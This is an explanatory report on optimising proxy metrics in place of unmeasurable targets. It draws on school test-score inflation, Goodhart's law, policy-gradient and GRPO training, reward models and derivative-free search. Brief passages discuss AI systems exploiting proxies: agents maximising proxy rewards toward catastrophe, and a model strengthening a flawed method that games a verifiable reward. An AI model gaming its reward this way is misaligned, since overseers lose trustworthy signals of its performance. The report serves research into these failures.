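# Optimising an Unmeasurable Target Through Proxy Metrics: What the Objective Must Be Like

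## What it means to improve something that cannot be measured

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they care about but cannot measure. Climate scientists, for example, use the width of tree rings to estimate the climate of past centuries, without trying to change the rings. People who optimise a proxy attempt something more ambitious. They increase it repeatedly, hoping that the quantity it stands for will rise too.

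A school's staff want their pupils to learn, but the only evidence of learning they can see is test scores. Each term they change something and keep the change if the scores go up. Suppose the average starts at 62 out of 100. A new textbook brings it to 64, and they keep the textbook. Longer lessons bring it down to 63, and they go back to the old timetable. Weekly practice on past papers brings it to 69, and they keep the practice. The average has risen seven points over the year, but learning may have risen a lot, a little or not at all. In the staff's records, the practice papers look like a better idea than the textbook. When does a procedure like this improve learning, and what do learning and test scores have to be like for it to work?

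### The improvement loop

The target, U, is the quantity one wants to improve, and the proxy, M, is the measurable quantity one improves in its place. Both are functions that assign a number to every state the school could be in. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set up the problem this way in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A "regulator", meaning whoever makes the choices, has a true goal that gives every state a value, but knows too little to act on that value and so acts on a metric instead.

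An improvement loop is any procedure that changes something, scores the result with M and uses the score to choose the next change. The school's routine is one example, usually called hill-climbing. It tries a changed state x′ from the present state x and moves there only if M(x′) is greater than M(x). The same routine is used in *karpathy/autoresearch*, a project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an AI agent the training code of a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and computes its prediction error on a validation text. It keeps the edit if the error fell and reverts it otherwise. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

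Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, replaces the blind trial with a calculation. The gradient of M at x, written ∇M(x), is the direction in which M rises fastest from x, together with how steeply it rises. Each step moves from x to x + η∇M(x), where η is a small number that sets the length of the step. (Engineers usually state the rule as going down an error, hence "descent"; reverse the sign and it is the same rule.)

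Picking the best of many candidates, such as a hundred job applicants or draft answers, can also be done as a loop. One draws a candidate, scores it, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and draws again. The result is the same as scoring all the candidates at once and keeping the top one. This loop is unusual only in that each change replaces the whole candidate.

None of these rules uses U, so the effect on the target depends on how U and M are related across the states that the search visits, and therefore on how far the search goes. Researchers call this optimisation pressure and measure it in steps, candidates tried or distance from the starting behaviour. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator sets a threshold c and permits only states in which M is at least c, so raising c adds pressure. A school applies far more pressure by spending ten years choosing its timetable, teachers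 and intake by their effect on scores than by changing one textbook.

### Three ways for a target to be out of reach

Some targets can be measured, but the measurement is too slow, too expensive or too noisy to take at every step. Karpathy's agent found some twenty improvements on a model of depth 12, and Karpathy then applied them to a larger one of depth 24. Running the larger model for every edit would have slowed the search badly, but one run at the end was practical. American school statistics present a similar problem. The economist Tom Kane and his colleagues estimate how far pupils have recovered from the pandemic, relying on the federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, for the main trends. Its 2025 scores were not yet out, so for the change from 2024 to 2025 they used the states' own tests, which were available sooner but, as Chalkbeat (2026) reported, show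 a more optimistic picture than the federal test.

Other targets can be measured only later, or only in part. If a school exists to give its pupils a better adult life, their earnings at 25 are relevant evidence, but they are known only about nine years after the pupils sat their tests at 16. The school can use that evidence to decide what to do for later pupils, but not to choose between two textbooks this term. An examination measures knowledge of a subject only in part, because it covers a sample of the material.

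The hardest targets are those that can be observed only when it is too late to act. A sea wall may already be strong enough to withstand the worst storm of the century, but engineers cannot be certain until that storm comes. Some researchers think the alignment of advanced AI systems, roughly whether they pursue what their developers intend, is a target of this kind.

Being unmeasurable is a different matter from being undefined. The number of fish in the North Sea at noon today is a definite whole number that nobody will ever know. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the machine-learning version. Developers want a model with low error over every situation it will meet after release, the "population distribution". The average error over that distribution has an exact definition, but nobody has access to the distribution, so training minimises the average over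 a finite dataset or a simulation instead. The authors then split the trained model's shortfall, compared with the best possible model, into three parts:

- approximation error, because the network cannot represent the best function;
- estimation error, because the data are a finite and often biased sample;
- optimisation error, because the search stops before it reaches the best available setting.

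The three terms add up exactly to the shortfall, which can never be negative. Both facts can be proved, even though in practice nobody can compute the terms, since each one depends on the inaccessible average. One can reason about U in the same way, without measuring it.

Writing an equation for a quantity does not guarantee that the quantity is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a "capability-control gap" as AI capability minus society's capacity to control it, but acknowledges that the two have no calibrated common scale, so the equation is only conceptual notation. Until someone fixes the units, the question of whether a given proxy tracks the gap has no answer. "Learning" falls between a defined quantity and an undefined one. A school's staff have to settle whether they mean reading speed, the ability to argue a case, or what a child still remembers a year later.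 After that, one state of the school contains more learning than another, whether or not anyone can tell which.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known statement about proxies under pressure comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart helped the Bank of England estimate how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending, but it broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relationship failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to steer by. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he wrote in a half-joking footnote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar wording comes from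 *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is a number that people have orders to raise, so it corresponds to M, not U.) She was adapting a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made the point before any of them, in a talk given in Hungary in May 1974 and published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that Campbell discovered it first and Goodhart later did so independently. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana,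 where private contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to items on that test.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways the link between a goal and its metric can fail. In regressional failure, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. In extremal failure, the search reaches conditions unlike those in which the link was observed, as when a gale exceeds the range of a wind gauge. In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when a teacher alters marks, which raises the metric without improving learning. In adversarial failure, other people exploit the metric for their own goals, as in the possibly legendary story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

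### What the adage leaves open

Strathern's sentence doesn't specify how much pressure makes a measure stop being good or how much damage results. It also concerns only the measure. A score can become a worse guide to learning while learning keeps increasing, as Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model shows. In that model, the metric M equals the goal U plus random error. States selected for a very high M will predictably have a U below their M, but their U is still expected to be higher than it would be without the selection.

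Evidence from schools is ambiguous in the same way. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district in the United States that had changed its official test after 1986. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is one school month. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of the old test, dropped to 3.7 on the new one, and had risen to 4.3 by 1990. When the researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, the median was 3.83. This was four months below the 1986 figure and, after adjusting for differences between the tests' national norms, about six months below the district's own result on the new test. Lack of effort on a test without consequences is unlikely to explain this, because pupils who sat a parallel form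 of the new test for the researchers scored within a month of their official results.

So the rise on the new test did not carry over to the old one, and the official scores overstated what third-graders knew, by varying amounts. In reading, the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, although its score on the old test had also fallen by roughly four months since 1986. The scores don't show whether the children knew less than before, because teachers in 1986 were preparing pupils for the old test, which probably inflated those scores too.

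We can learn what happened to the target itself only by waiting. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated each high school mainly by the share of pupils who passed a state test, and it raised the pass rate needed for each rating over the years. A school could therefore be safe one year and on the edge of a different rating the next, which let the researchers compare neighbouring year-groups in the same school under different amounts of pressure. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* gives the results for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Where the school was in danger of the lowest rating, these pupils did better on the tenth-grade mathematics test, were 1.3 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and earned about $300 a year more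 at 25. Where the school was trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating, they were 0.7 points less likely to earn a degree and earned $748 a year less.

The state, decade and test were the same in both cases, but the long-run effects had opposite signs. The researchers attribute the difference to schools taking the easiest route to a better rating. Schools near the bottom were large, with many failing pupils in each year-group, and could improve their rating only by teaching more mathematics to a lot of them. Schools near the top were smaller and needed to change only a few scores. Some did it by classifying weak pupils as needing special education, which removed their results from the count and put them in less demanding courses. If the researchers are right, whether a proxy is safe to optimise depends partly on the available ways to raise it, which cannot be inferred from even a strong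 correlation between scores and later success.

The Texas system was a model for No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that imposed sanctions on schools whose results repeatedly failed to improve. The policy is still debated, and Education Week (2026) reported on researchers who argue that the later loosening of those rules could have helped trigger a decline in American pupils' achievement. We cannot judge from Goodhart's law whether they are right.

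Theoretical work shows how a proxy's effect depends on how strongly it is optimised. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy reward carrying limited information about the true one. A sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the amount of information is astronomically large. Yet for any amount, however small, and under a mild condition, some proxy makes things better than they are now, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this second result Goldilocks' law. It proves that such a proxy exists, but not how to recognise the right proxy or the right limit. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone could find the limit beforehand. They argue that, without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and intention, we can't distinguish a harmless gap from one that will become disastrous under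 strong optimisation. They conclude that developers should cap the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Their premise also supports a more modest conclusion, that the gap is worth describing wherever possible.

Such a description can include four conditions, which people often confuse. Differentiability means that M or U has a well-defined gradient at every point, which the loop may or may not need in order to work. Shared direction means that the next step that raises M from the current position also raises U. Monotonicity is stronger and requires that U never fall as M rises anywhere in the range the search will cover. Tolerable error is how far M can randomly deviate from U before a loop that keeps the highest scorer is selecting mostly for luck. A proxy can fail one of these conditions and still be useful. The Texas pass rate has no useful gradient because it moves in jumps, one pupil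 at a time, but raising it in the schools near the bottom helped the weakest pupils.

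## Whether the objective has to be differentiable

The target does not have to be differentiable for an improvement loop to run, because no step of the loop uses the target. Suppose one school defines learning as the number of pupils who can read a newspaper unaided, which changes only in whole numbers, and another defines it as average reading speed, which changes smoothly. If both schools start from the same state and use the same tests and routine, they will make the same changes in the same order. The target's smoothness matters only for proving something about the loop, such as how much one small step will raise the target.

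Even when the target is smooth, it may be impossible to compute its gradient. The blog post *Optimizing things*, about choosing metrics for products such as film recommenders, takes shareholder value as a company's real goal and explains why nobody can differentiate it with respect to a model's settings. The relationship is highly random and depends on outside events, and nobody can go back and observe what other settings would have produced. The post therefore recommends a proxy that correlates with the goal, can be tested on separate outcomes, is quick to measure and has little noise, but does not list differentiability as a criterion.

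The proxy's score on a single attempt can be discontinuous, as long as the average score over many attempts changes smoothly with whatever the search adjusts.

### How a pass/fail score acquires a gradient

A darts player throws at a bullseye that extends 1 cm to either side of its centre, and only horizontal error counts. Each throw scores 1 for a hit or 0 for a miss. The player's hand wobbles, so throws land around the point of aim with a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 2% of throws hit when the aim is 3 cm off, 16% when it is 2 cm off, 48% when it is 1 cm off, and 68% when it is perfect. The hit rate rises smoothly as the aim improves, even though the score for a single throw does not. A machine with no wobble would always miss at both 3 cm and 2 cm off, so its operator couldn't tell from the scores which aim was better.

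Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, relies on the same averaging. A language model's parameters θ are adjustable numbers that determine the probability p(x; θ) of each possible answer x. A program or a person gives each answer a reward R(x), such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ p(x; θ) R(x), summed over all possible answers.

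To find the gradient of J, differentiate each term. The reward for a given answer doesn't depend on θ, so only the probability changes:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(x) ∇p(x; θ)

No one can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which rearranges to ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting that gives

∇J(θ) = Σ p(x; θ) R(x) ∇log p(x; θ) = E[R(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]

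The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so one can estimate it by generating some answers, multiplying each one's reward by its ∇log p, and taking the mean. Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, which is unrelated to test scores. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the technique to the 1960s and notes that, surprisingly, a single simulation is enough to estimate the whole gradient. The obvious alternative is to adjust each parameter in turn and measure the effect on the average reward.

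The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the conditions for the derivation. The probabilities must change smoothly with θ, and R and p together must allow the order of summing and differentiating to be swapped. R itself does not have to be differentiable. One of the survey's examples is an objective that equals 1 if a new design beats the best so far and 0 otherwise.

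The method's weakness is that its estimates can vary a lot from one sample to the next. The survey finds that, on a simple quadratic score, they generally vary more than estimates from methods that differentiate the score directly, but those methods cannot be used on a score that jumps. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward removes some of the variation. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log p zero.

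### Gradients too small to use

Take a model with one parameter and two possible answers, which gives the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function. For the right answer ∇log p works out as 1 − p, and for the wrong one the corresponding term is −p. With rewards of 1 and 0, the identity gives

∇J = p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p)

The function is differentiable everywhere, but its gradient is 0.25 at a success rate of p = 0.5 and only about a millionth at p = one in a million. With exact gradients and a step size of η = 1, the model would need 14 steps to get from a 10% success rate to 50%, but about a million steps to get there from one in a million.

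In practice the gradient has to be estimated from samples, and nearly all of them are failures. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this two-answer model under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used way of training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The model doesn't change until a group contains both a success and a failure. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in a million, that takes 125,000 groups on average.

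A group also provides no gradient when every answer is right. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that uniform groups contribute nothing and that the size of the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. For pass/fail rewards, this is greatest when the probability of success is 0.5, which is also where *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) locates the strongest signal. The usual form of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which compensates a little for the rarity of successes. By the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a lone success among 16 answers gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. However, a lone success gets this large weight even if it was a lucky guess. Engineers can also discard uniform groups and draw new ones,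 as DAPO does according to *EP-GRPO* (2026), but this doesn't help if no answer ever succeeds.

A model may fail to learn from a reward that it earns too rarely at the start. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Neither percentage is a general threshold, because the models differed in more than their starting rates and the threshold must depend on how many answers one can sample.

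Scores on a continuous scale can fail to guide training for the same reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the proxy. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even an accurate reward model can lead to slow training if its reward variance is low, meaning that its scores differ little among the answers the language model is likely to give at the start. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, measured by either the proxy or the target, grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this lower bound tenfold. For example, squeezing the true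 rewards of all the likely answers together without changing their order keeps every comparison correct but makes the objective nearly flat.

Razin and colleagues built such a reward model and used it to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the target. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models, put on the same scale, had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The target rose significantly more slowly under the squeezed model than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies raised the target faster than training on the target itself, whose variance was 0.256. But with longer training on a proxy, the target levelled off sooner and could fall.

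They also found that the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another, because the variance depends on which answers the model being trained is likely to give. How well a proxy works for training therefore depends on the learner as well as the proxy. This doesn't matter if one draws many answers and keeps the top-scoring one. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because squeezing the scores together doesn't change which answer ranks first.

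### Searching without derivatives

The oldest substitute for a gradient is the finite difference, which is found by changing one adjustable quantity by a small amount h, measuring how much M changes, and dividing by h. Doing this for n quantities takes n + 1 measurements. That is practical for an oven with a temperature dial and a timer, but a model with a billion parameters would need a billion and one measurements for every step.

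Evolution strategies make N copies of the current parameters, add different random noise to all the parameters in each copy, and score the copies. They then move the parameters by an average of the noise in which high-scoring copies count for more. The update takes θ to θ + α(1/N)Σ Rₙεₙ, where εₙ is the noise in copy n, Rₙ is its normalised score and α is the step size. This is the score-function identity again, with the randomness in the parameters instead of the answers. For Gaussian noise of width σ, ∇log p is ε/σ. The search therefore climbs a smoothed version of M, which has a gradient even where M itself jumps.

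Many researchers assumed that this would be hopeless with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a total, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 0.1% correct to 14.4%, while GRPO reached at most 0.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 55.1%.

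Other methods use even less information, only which of two candidates scored higher. The school uses such a method when it keeps a new textbook if the average goes up. Replacing M with g(M), where g is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change the method's choices, because g(M(x′)) is greater than g(M(x)) exactly when M(x′) is greater than M(x). If the school squared its averages of 62, 64, 63 and 69, or added 100 to every average above 65, the staff would still keep the textbook, drop the longer lessons and keep the practice papers. Adding 100 puts a sudden jump into the score, but this has no effect because the method only compares which number is larger.

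Methods that average scores can favour a different option after a strictly increasing change to the scores. Suppose one option always scores 50 and another scores 0 or 90 with equal chance. The first has the higher average, 50 against 45, but if the scores are squared, the second has the higher average, 4,050 against 2,500. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) avoids this problem by replacing each score with its rank among the candidates, which a strictly increasing change does not affect.

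Optimising without gradients takes more measurements, especially when they are noisy. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) quantifies the difference for objectives with a single optimum and definite curvature all around it, the easiest kind to search. If each measurement of the objective has random error of variance σ², then after T measurements in n dimensions the worst-case expected shortfall from the optimum is at least proportional to √(nσ²/T), whatever the method. With noisy gradients, the shortfall shrinks like 1/T. Cutting it tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many noisy measurements but only ten times as many noisy gradients. Going from 10 adjustable quantities to 1,000 also multiplies the minimum number of measurements by a hundred. Without noise, the disadvantage is much smaller, a factor that grows as a low power of n.

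Jamieson and colleagues also found that comparisons are nearly as good as scores. Their algorithm picks one of the n quantities at random and finds its best value by repeatedly halving the search range. It uses only better-or-worse comparisons, repeating each one until the result is reliable. Under Gaussian error, its shortfall shrinks with T at the same rate as that of the best possible method that uses scores. The shortfall may be up to n times larger, and they left open whether that factor can be removed.

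An objective with n inputs may depend on far fewer than n directions. *Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for objectives that depend on only k directions. The number of measurements it needs grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of n, and it stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the objective. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) explains why irrelevant dimensions can be harmless. Any part of a random step that doesn't affect the score doesn't affect the comparison either, so the search proceeds as if those dimensions didn't exist. The paper's result covers objectives with many peaks. The number of comparisons needed to reach a point with slope below ε grows as k/ε², though that point may be only a minor peak.

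Many people who optimise a proxy can run only a few trials. *Optimizing things* estimates that a two-week trial of two versions of a product yields roughly one bit of information, which is which version won. A school that tries one change a term gets three such results a year.

### What the search needs instead

Every method described so far uses the scores of past candidates to decide where to look next. This helps only if nearby candidates tend to have similar value.

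A lock with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, and only one opens it. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a setting with 19 switches right scores no better than one with none right. A burglar will then need about 524,000 tries on average, and no strategy can reduce that. If a display shows how many switches are right, the burglar can flip each switch in turn, flip it back if the number falls, and open the lock after at most 21 readings. Both scores have their maximum at the same setting, and neither has a derivative, because a switch has no positions between on and off.

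Averaging over random behaviour doesn't help the burglar. If each of the 20 switches is set at random, with an adjustable probability of being on, the chance of opening the lock is a smooth function of those probabilities. But that chance starts at about one in a million, where the gradient is far too small to follow.

Clay and colleagues made a similar change to their quotation task, replacing the exact-match test with a reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the quotation. Edit distance is a whole number and no more differentiable than the exact-match test, but the reward increases as the answer gets closer to the quotation. They found that with a sufficiently dense and correct reward, training can teach behaviour that the model almost never produced before. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow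 Policy Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a mathematical model of an agent learning to move to a particular place. When only a small region earns a reward, learning time grows exponentially with the initial error and with the number of spatial dimensions, but withholding the reward until the end of the journey does not cause the slow learning.

Partial credit has to be based on something, though. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long, and asked for the route to a named endpoint. The model never succeeded, so standard training had nothing to work with. Two more elaborate methods scored each step of the reasoning by how often attempts that continued from it succeeded, but none did, so every step scored zero. Using a stronger model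 to make those continuations produced plenty of non-zero scores, but the learner still failed. Mixing in easier maps with five paths of five points worked. Two other kinds of easier map did not, because with two paths of five points the model learned to check only two paths, and with five paths of two points it could find the answer by looking up a single entry in a list. An easier task is useful if the skill it teaches is part of the harder one.

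Whether good candidates have good neighbours also depends on where the search begins. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the parameters of trained language models and counted how often performance on a task improved. The proportion rose steadily with model size, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Good solutions are very rare around an untrained network, but around a large trained one they are dense enough that Gan and Isola call them a thicket. By trying 5,000 random changes, keeping the best 50 models and letting those vote on each answer, they mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation, though some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. This density probably explains why Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 noisy copies. It also fits the finding in *Evolution Strategies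 at the Hyperscale* (2025) that training a language model from scratch by such methods requires large populations. Optimising a proxy this way carries a risk, because the changes that most improved one task tended to make others worse.

Even when neighbouring settings have similar scores, a search can miss the best one. Suppose a dial has nine settings that score 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Neighbouring scores never differ by more than two points, and a smooth curve can pass through all nine. A hill-climber that starts at the first setting moves up to 5 and stops, because both neighbours are worse. Gradient ascent on the smooth curve stops in about the same place, where the gradient is zero. Both methods would have to go down to 3 before they could reach 10.

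Researchers in evolutionary computation call an objective deceptive when following it leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens only when they push further in. A search that scored the distance between the fingers would reject the only move that works. Lehman and Stanley propose novelty search, which ignores the objective and keeps candidates whose behaviour differs from anything seen before. In a maze with many deceptive dead ends, it produced robots that reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit. In a second task, it produced two-legged walkers that went further than those selected for walking.

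Velez and Clune (2014) argue in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration* that a search with no goal need not get lost in the vast space of possible designs. Novelty search measures difference in the space of behaviours, which usually has few dimensions because the experimenter designs it that way. A robot's final position in a maze, for example, is just two numbers. The argument is a good one for mazes, but someone has to know in advance which few features of behaviour are worth varying. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search does not solve every problem. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the more general claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient becomes. Its experiments with increasingly difficult problems support this, although Gan and Isola's results suggest that a good enough starting point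 can make a hard task easy to search.

Deception also occurs in the training of language models. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a model can solve a problem in two ways. The correct way always earns the reward, and the flawed way gets the right answer half the time. If the model initially uses the correct way often enough, training strengthens it. If not, training can strengthen the flawed way and settle there, much as the hill-climber settles at 5.

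Lehman and Stanley could leave the objective out of their search because anyone can tell when a robot has reached the exit. A school that tried one novel timetable after another would still need a way to recognise the one under which its pupils learned most.

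## When a step that raises the proxy also raises the target

Shared direction depends only on the gradients of M and U at the current point, so it does not guarantee that later steps that raise M will also raise U.

### The angle between two gradients

Suppose a search moves from x to x + hg, where g = ∇M(x) is the gradient of the proxy M and h sets the size of the step. If the target U were linear, it would change by h(∇U · g). The dot product equals |∇U| |g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so the target rises if θ is below 90 degrees and falls if it is above.

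Most targets curve, and a long step can overshoot. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so that |∇U(x) − ∇U(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two points. After the search has travelled a distance r, the target's slope in the direction of travel may therefore have fallen by as much as Lr. Adding up that possible loss over a step of length h|g| gives

U(x + hg) − U(x) ≥ h(∇U · g) − (L/2)h²|g|²

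The gain is proportional to h and the possible loss to h², so if the angle between ∇U and g is below 90 degrees, any step with h below 2(∇U · g)/(L|g|²) raises the target.

Suppose the proxy and target gradients both have length 1 and are 80 degrees apart, with L = 1. The cosine of 80 degrees is 0.174, so a step of length h along the proxy's gradient changes the target by at least 0.174h − h²/2. This bound is positive for any h below about 0.35 and greatest at h = 0.174, where it equals 0.015. The best step along the target's own gradient guarantees a gain of 0.5, so following the proxy guarantees at most about 3% as much. In general, this fraction is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients.

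| Angle between gradients | Steps that certainly help | Best guaranteed gain, relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | below 2 | 100% |
| 45° | below 1.41 | 50% |
| 60° | below 1 | 25% |
| 80° | below 0.35 | 3% |
| 89° | below 0.035 | 0.03% |

An angle of 80 degrees can be much better than chance when there are many adjustable quantities. In a space of a million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.174, which corresponds to 80 degrees, would be very unlikely unless the proxy carried information about the target.

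The school doesn't know its gradient, so it tries one change at a time and keeps those that raise scores. If the changes are small and equally likely to go in any direction, a fraction 1 − θ/180 of those it keeps also raise learning. At 80 degrees, 56% of the kept changes raise learning and 44% lower it. On average, the kept changes still raise learning, by 17% as much as if the staff could select on learning itself.

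### An error that stays the same size

The angle usually changes as the search proceeds. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyse what happens over many steps when every gradient contains an error. They write the search direction as the true gradient plus a systematic bias b plus zero-mean noise. For a proxy, the bias is ∇M − ∇U. They assume that it satisfies

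|b|² ≤ m|∇U|² + ζ²

where m lies between 0 and 1. The part of the bias governed by m shrinks as the target's slope flattens out, but the part governed by ζ need not. If the noise has variance of at most σ² and the step size h is at most 1/L, their modified descent lemma, with the signs reversed for a target one wants to raise, is

expected change in U ≥ (h/2) × [(1 − m)|∇U|² − ζ² − hLσ²]

Progress is therefore certain only while |∇U|² is greater than (ζ² + hLσ²)/(1 − m). This condition is easy to satisfy far from the optimum, where the target rises steeply. Close to the optimum, the target's gradient becomes small, the fixed error ζ dominates, and the loop stalls. Smaller steps reduce the noise term but do not reduce ζ.

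If ζ is zero and there is no noise, the loop can still reach a point where the target's gradient vanishes, but it may need 1/(1 − m) times as many steps. The 80-degree proxy is an example, provided it keeps that angle throughout. Scaling it down to 0.174 of the target's slope makes the squared bias 97% of |∇U|². Then 1 − m is 0.03, the same 3% as before, and the loop takes about 33 times as many steps.

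A one-dimensional example shows the stalling region. Let the target be U = −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0, and the proxy be M = −(x − 1)²/2, which is highest at x = 1. Their slopes are −x and 1 − x, so the bias is always 1, with m = 0 and ζ = 1, and progress is certain while x is more than 1 away from zero. A search that starts at x = 10 moves left to x = 1, and the target rises throughout, from −50 to −0.5. A search that starts at x = −9 raises the target from −40.5 to 0, then lowers it to −0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. Both searches end 0.5 below the target's maximum, but only the search from the left overoptimises.

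The target's final shortfall from its maximum grows with the square of the error. If the proxy's peak were at x = 10, full optimisation would leave a shortfall of 50, and a search that started at x = 5 would lower the target from −12.5 to −50. Ajalloeian and Stich give a general bound for targets whose slope steepens away from the optimum, in the sense that |∇U|² is at least 2μ times the remaining shortfall. Without noise, the final shortfall is at most ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)). With μ = 1, ζ = 1 and m = 0, the bound equals the 0.5 in the example.

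Without that steepening, the loop may not stop anywhere near the optimum. Ajalloeian and Stich describe a function that, in this report's terms, is a target with a rounded top and a constant slope of 1 on either side. If the proxy's slope has a constant error of 2 pointing right, the proxy rises to the right everywhere. A search that starts to the right of the top then moves away from it forever, and the target falls without limit. Ajalloeian and Stich leave open whether a modified update rule could prevent this.

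So a fixed bias does the least harm where the target has the most room to improve. A school whose pupils cannot read can hardly raise its scores without teaching them to read, but if pupils already know the material, there may be little left to improve except exam technique. Accountability had opposite effects on Texas schools near the bottom and near the top of the ratings, which fits this pattern, although the researchers attributed this to the different ways each group could improve its rating.

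### Close in value, far apart in slope

The gap between a proxy's values and the target's, which people often use to judge the proxy, doesn't determine how much of the target is lost by following it. In the example with peaks at 0 and 1, M and U differ by x − 0.5, which grows without limit, yet following M leaves U only 0.5 below its maximum. A proxy with a much smaller gap can do worse. Let M = U + 0.01 sin(1000x), where U is again −x²/2. M is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by 10 cos(1000x), which is up to 10 in size. Near x = 5, U slopes down at a rate of about 5, and the ripple can be twice as steep. M therefore has a small peak about every 0.006 units, and gradient ascent with tiny steps from x = 5 stops at one of them almost immediately, leaving U near −12.5.

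A search that found the proxy's highest point would lose at most 0.02 on the target, because the proxy can overrate that point by at most 0.01 and underrate the target's true optimum by at most 0.01. Measuring the slope between points 0.1 apart would also work, because the ripple then distorts the estimate by at most 0.2. So a search that compares widely separated candidates only needs the proxy's values to be close to the target's, whereas a search that follows the local slope needs their slopes to be close.

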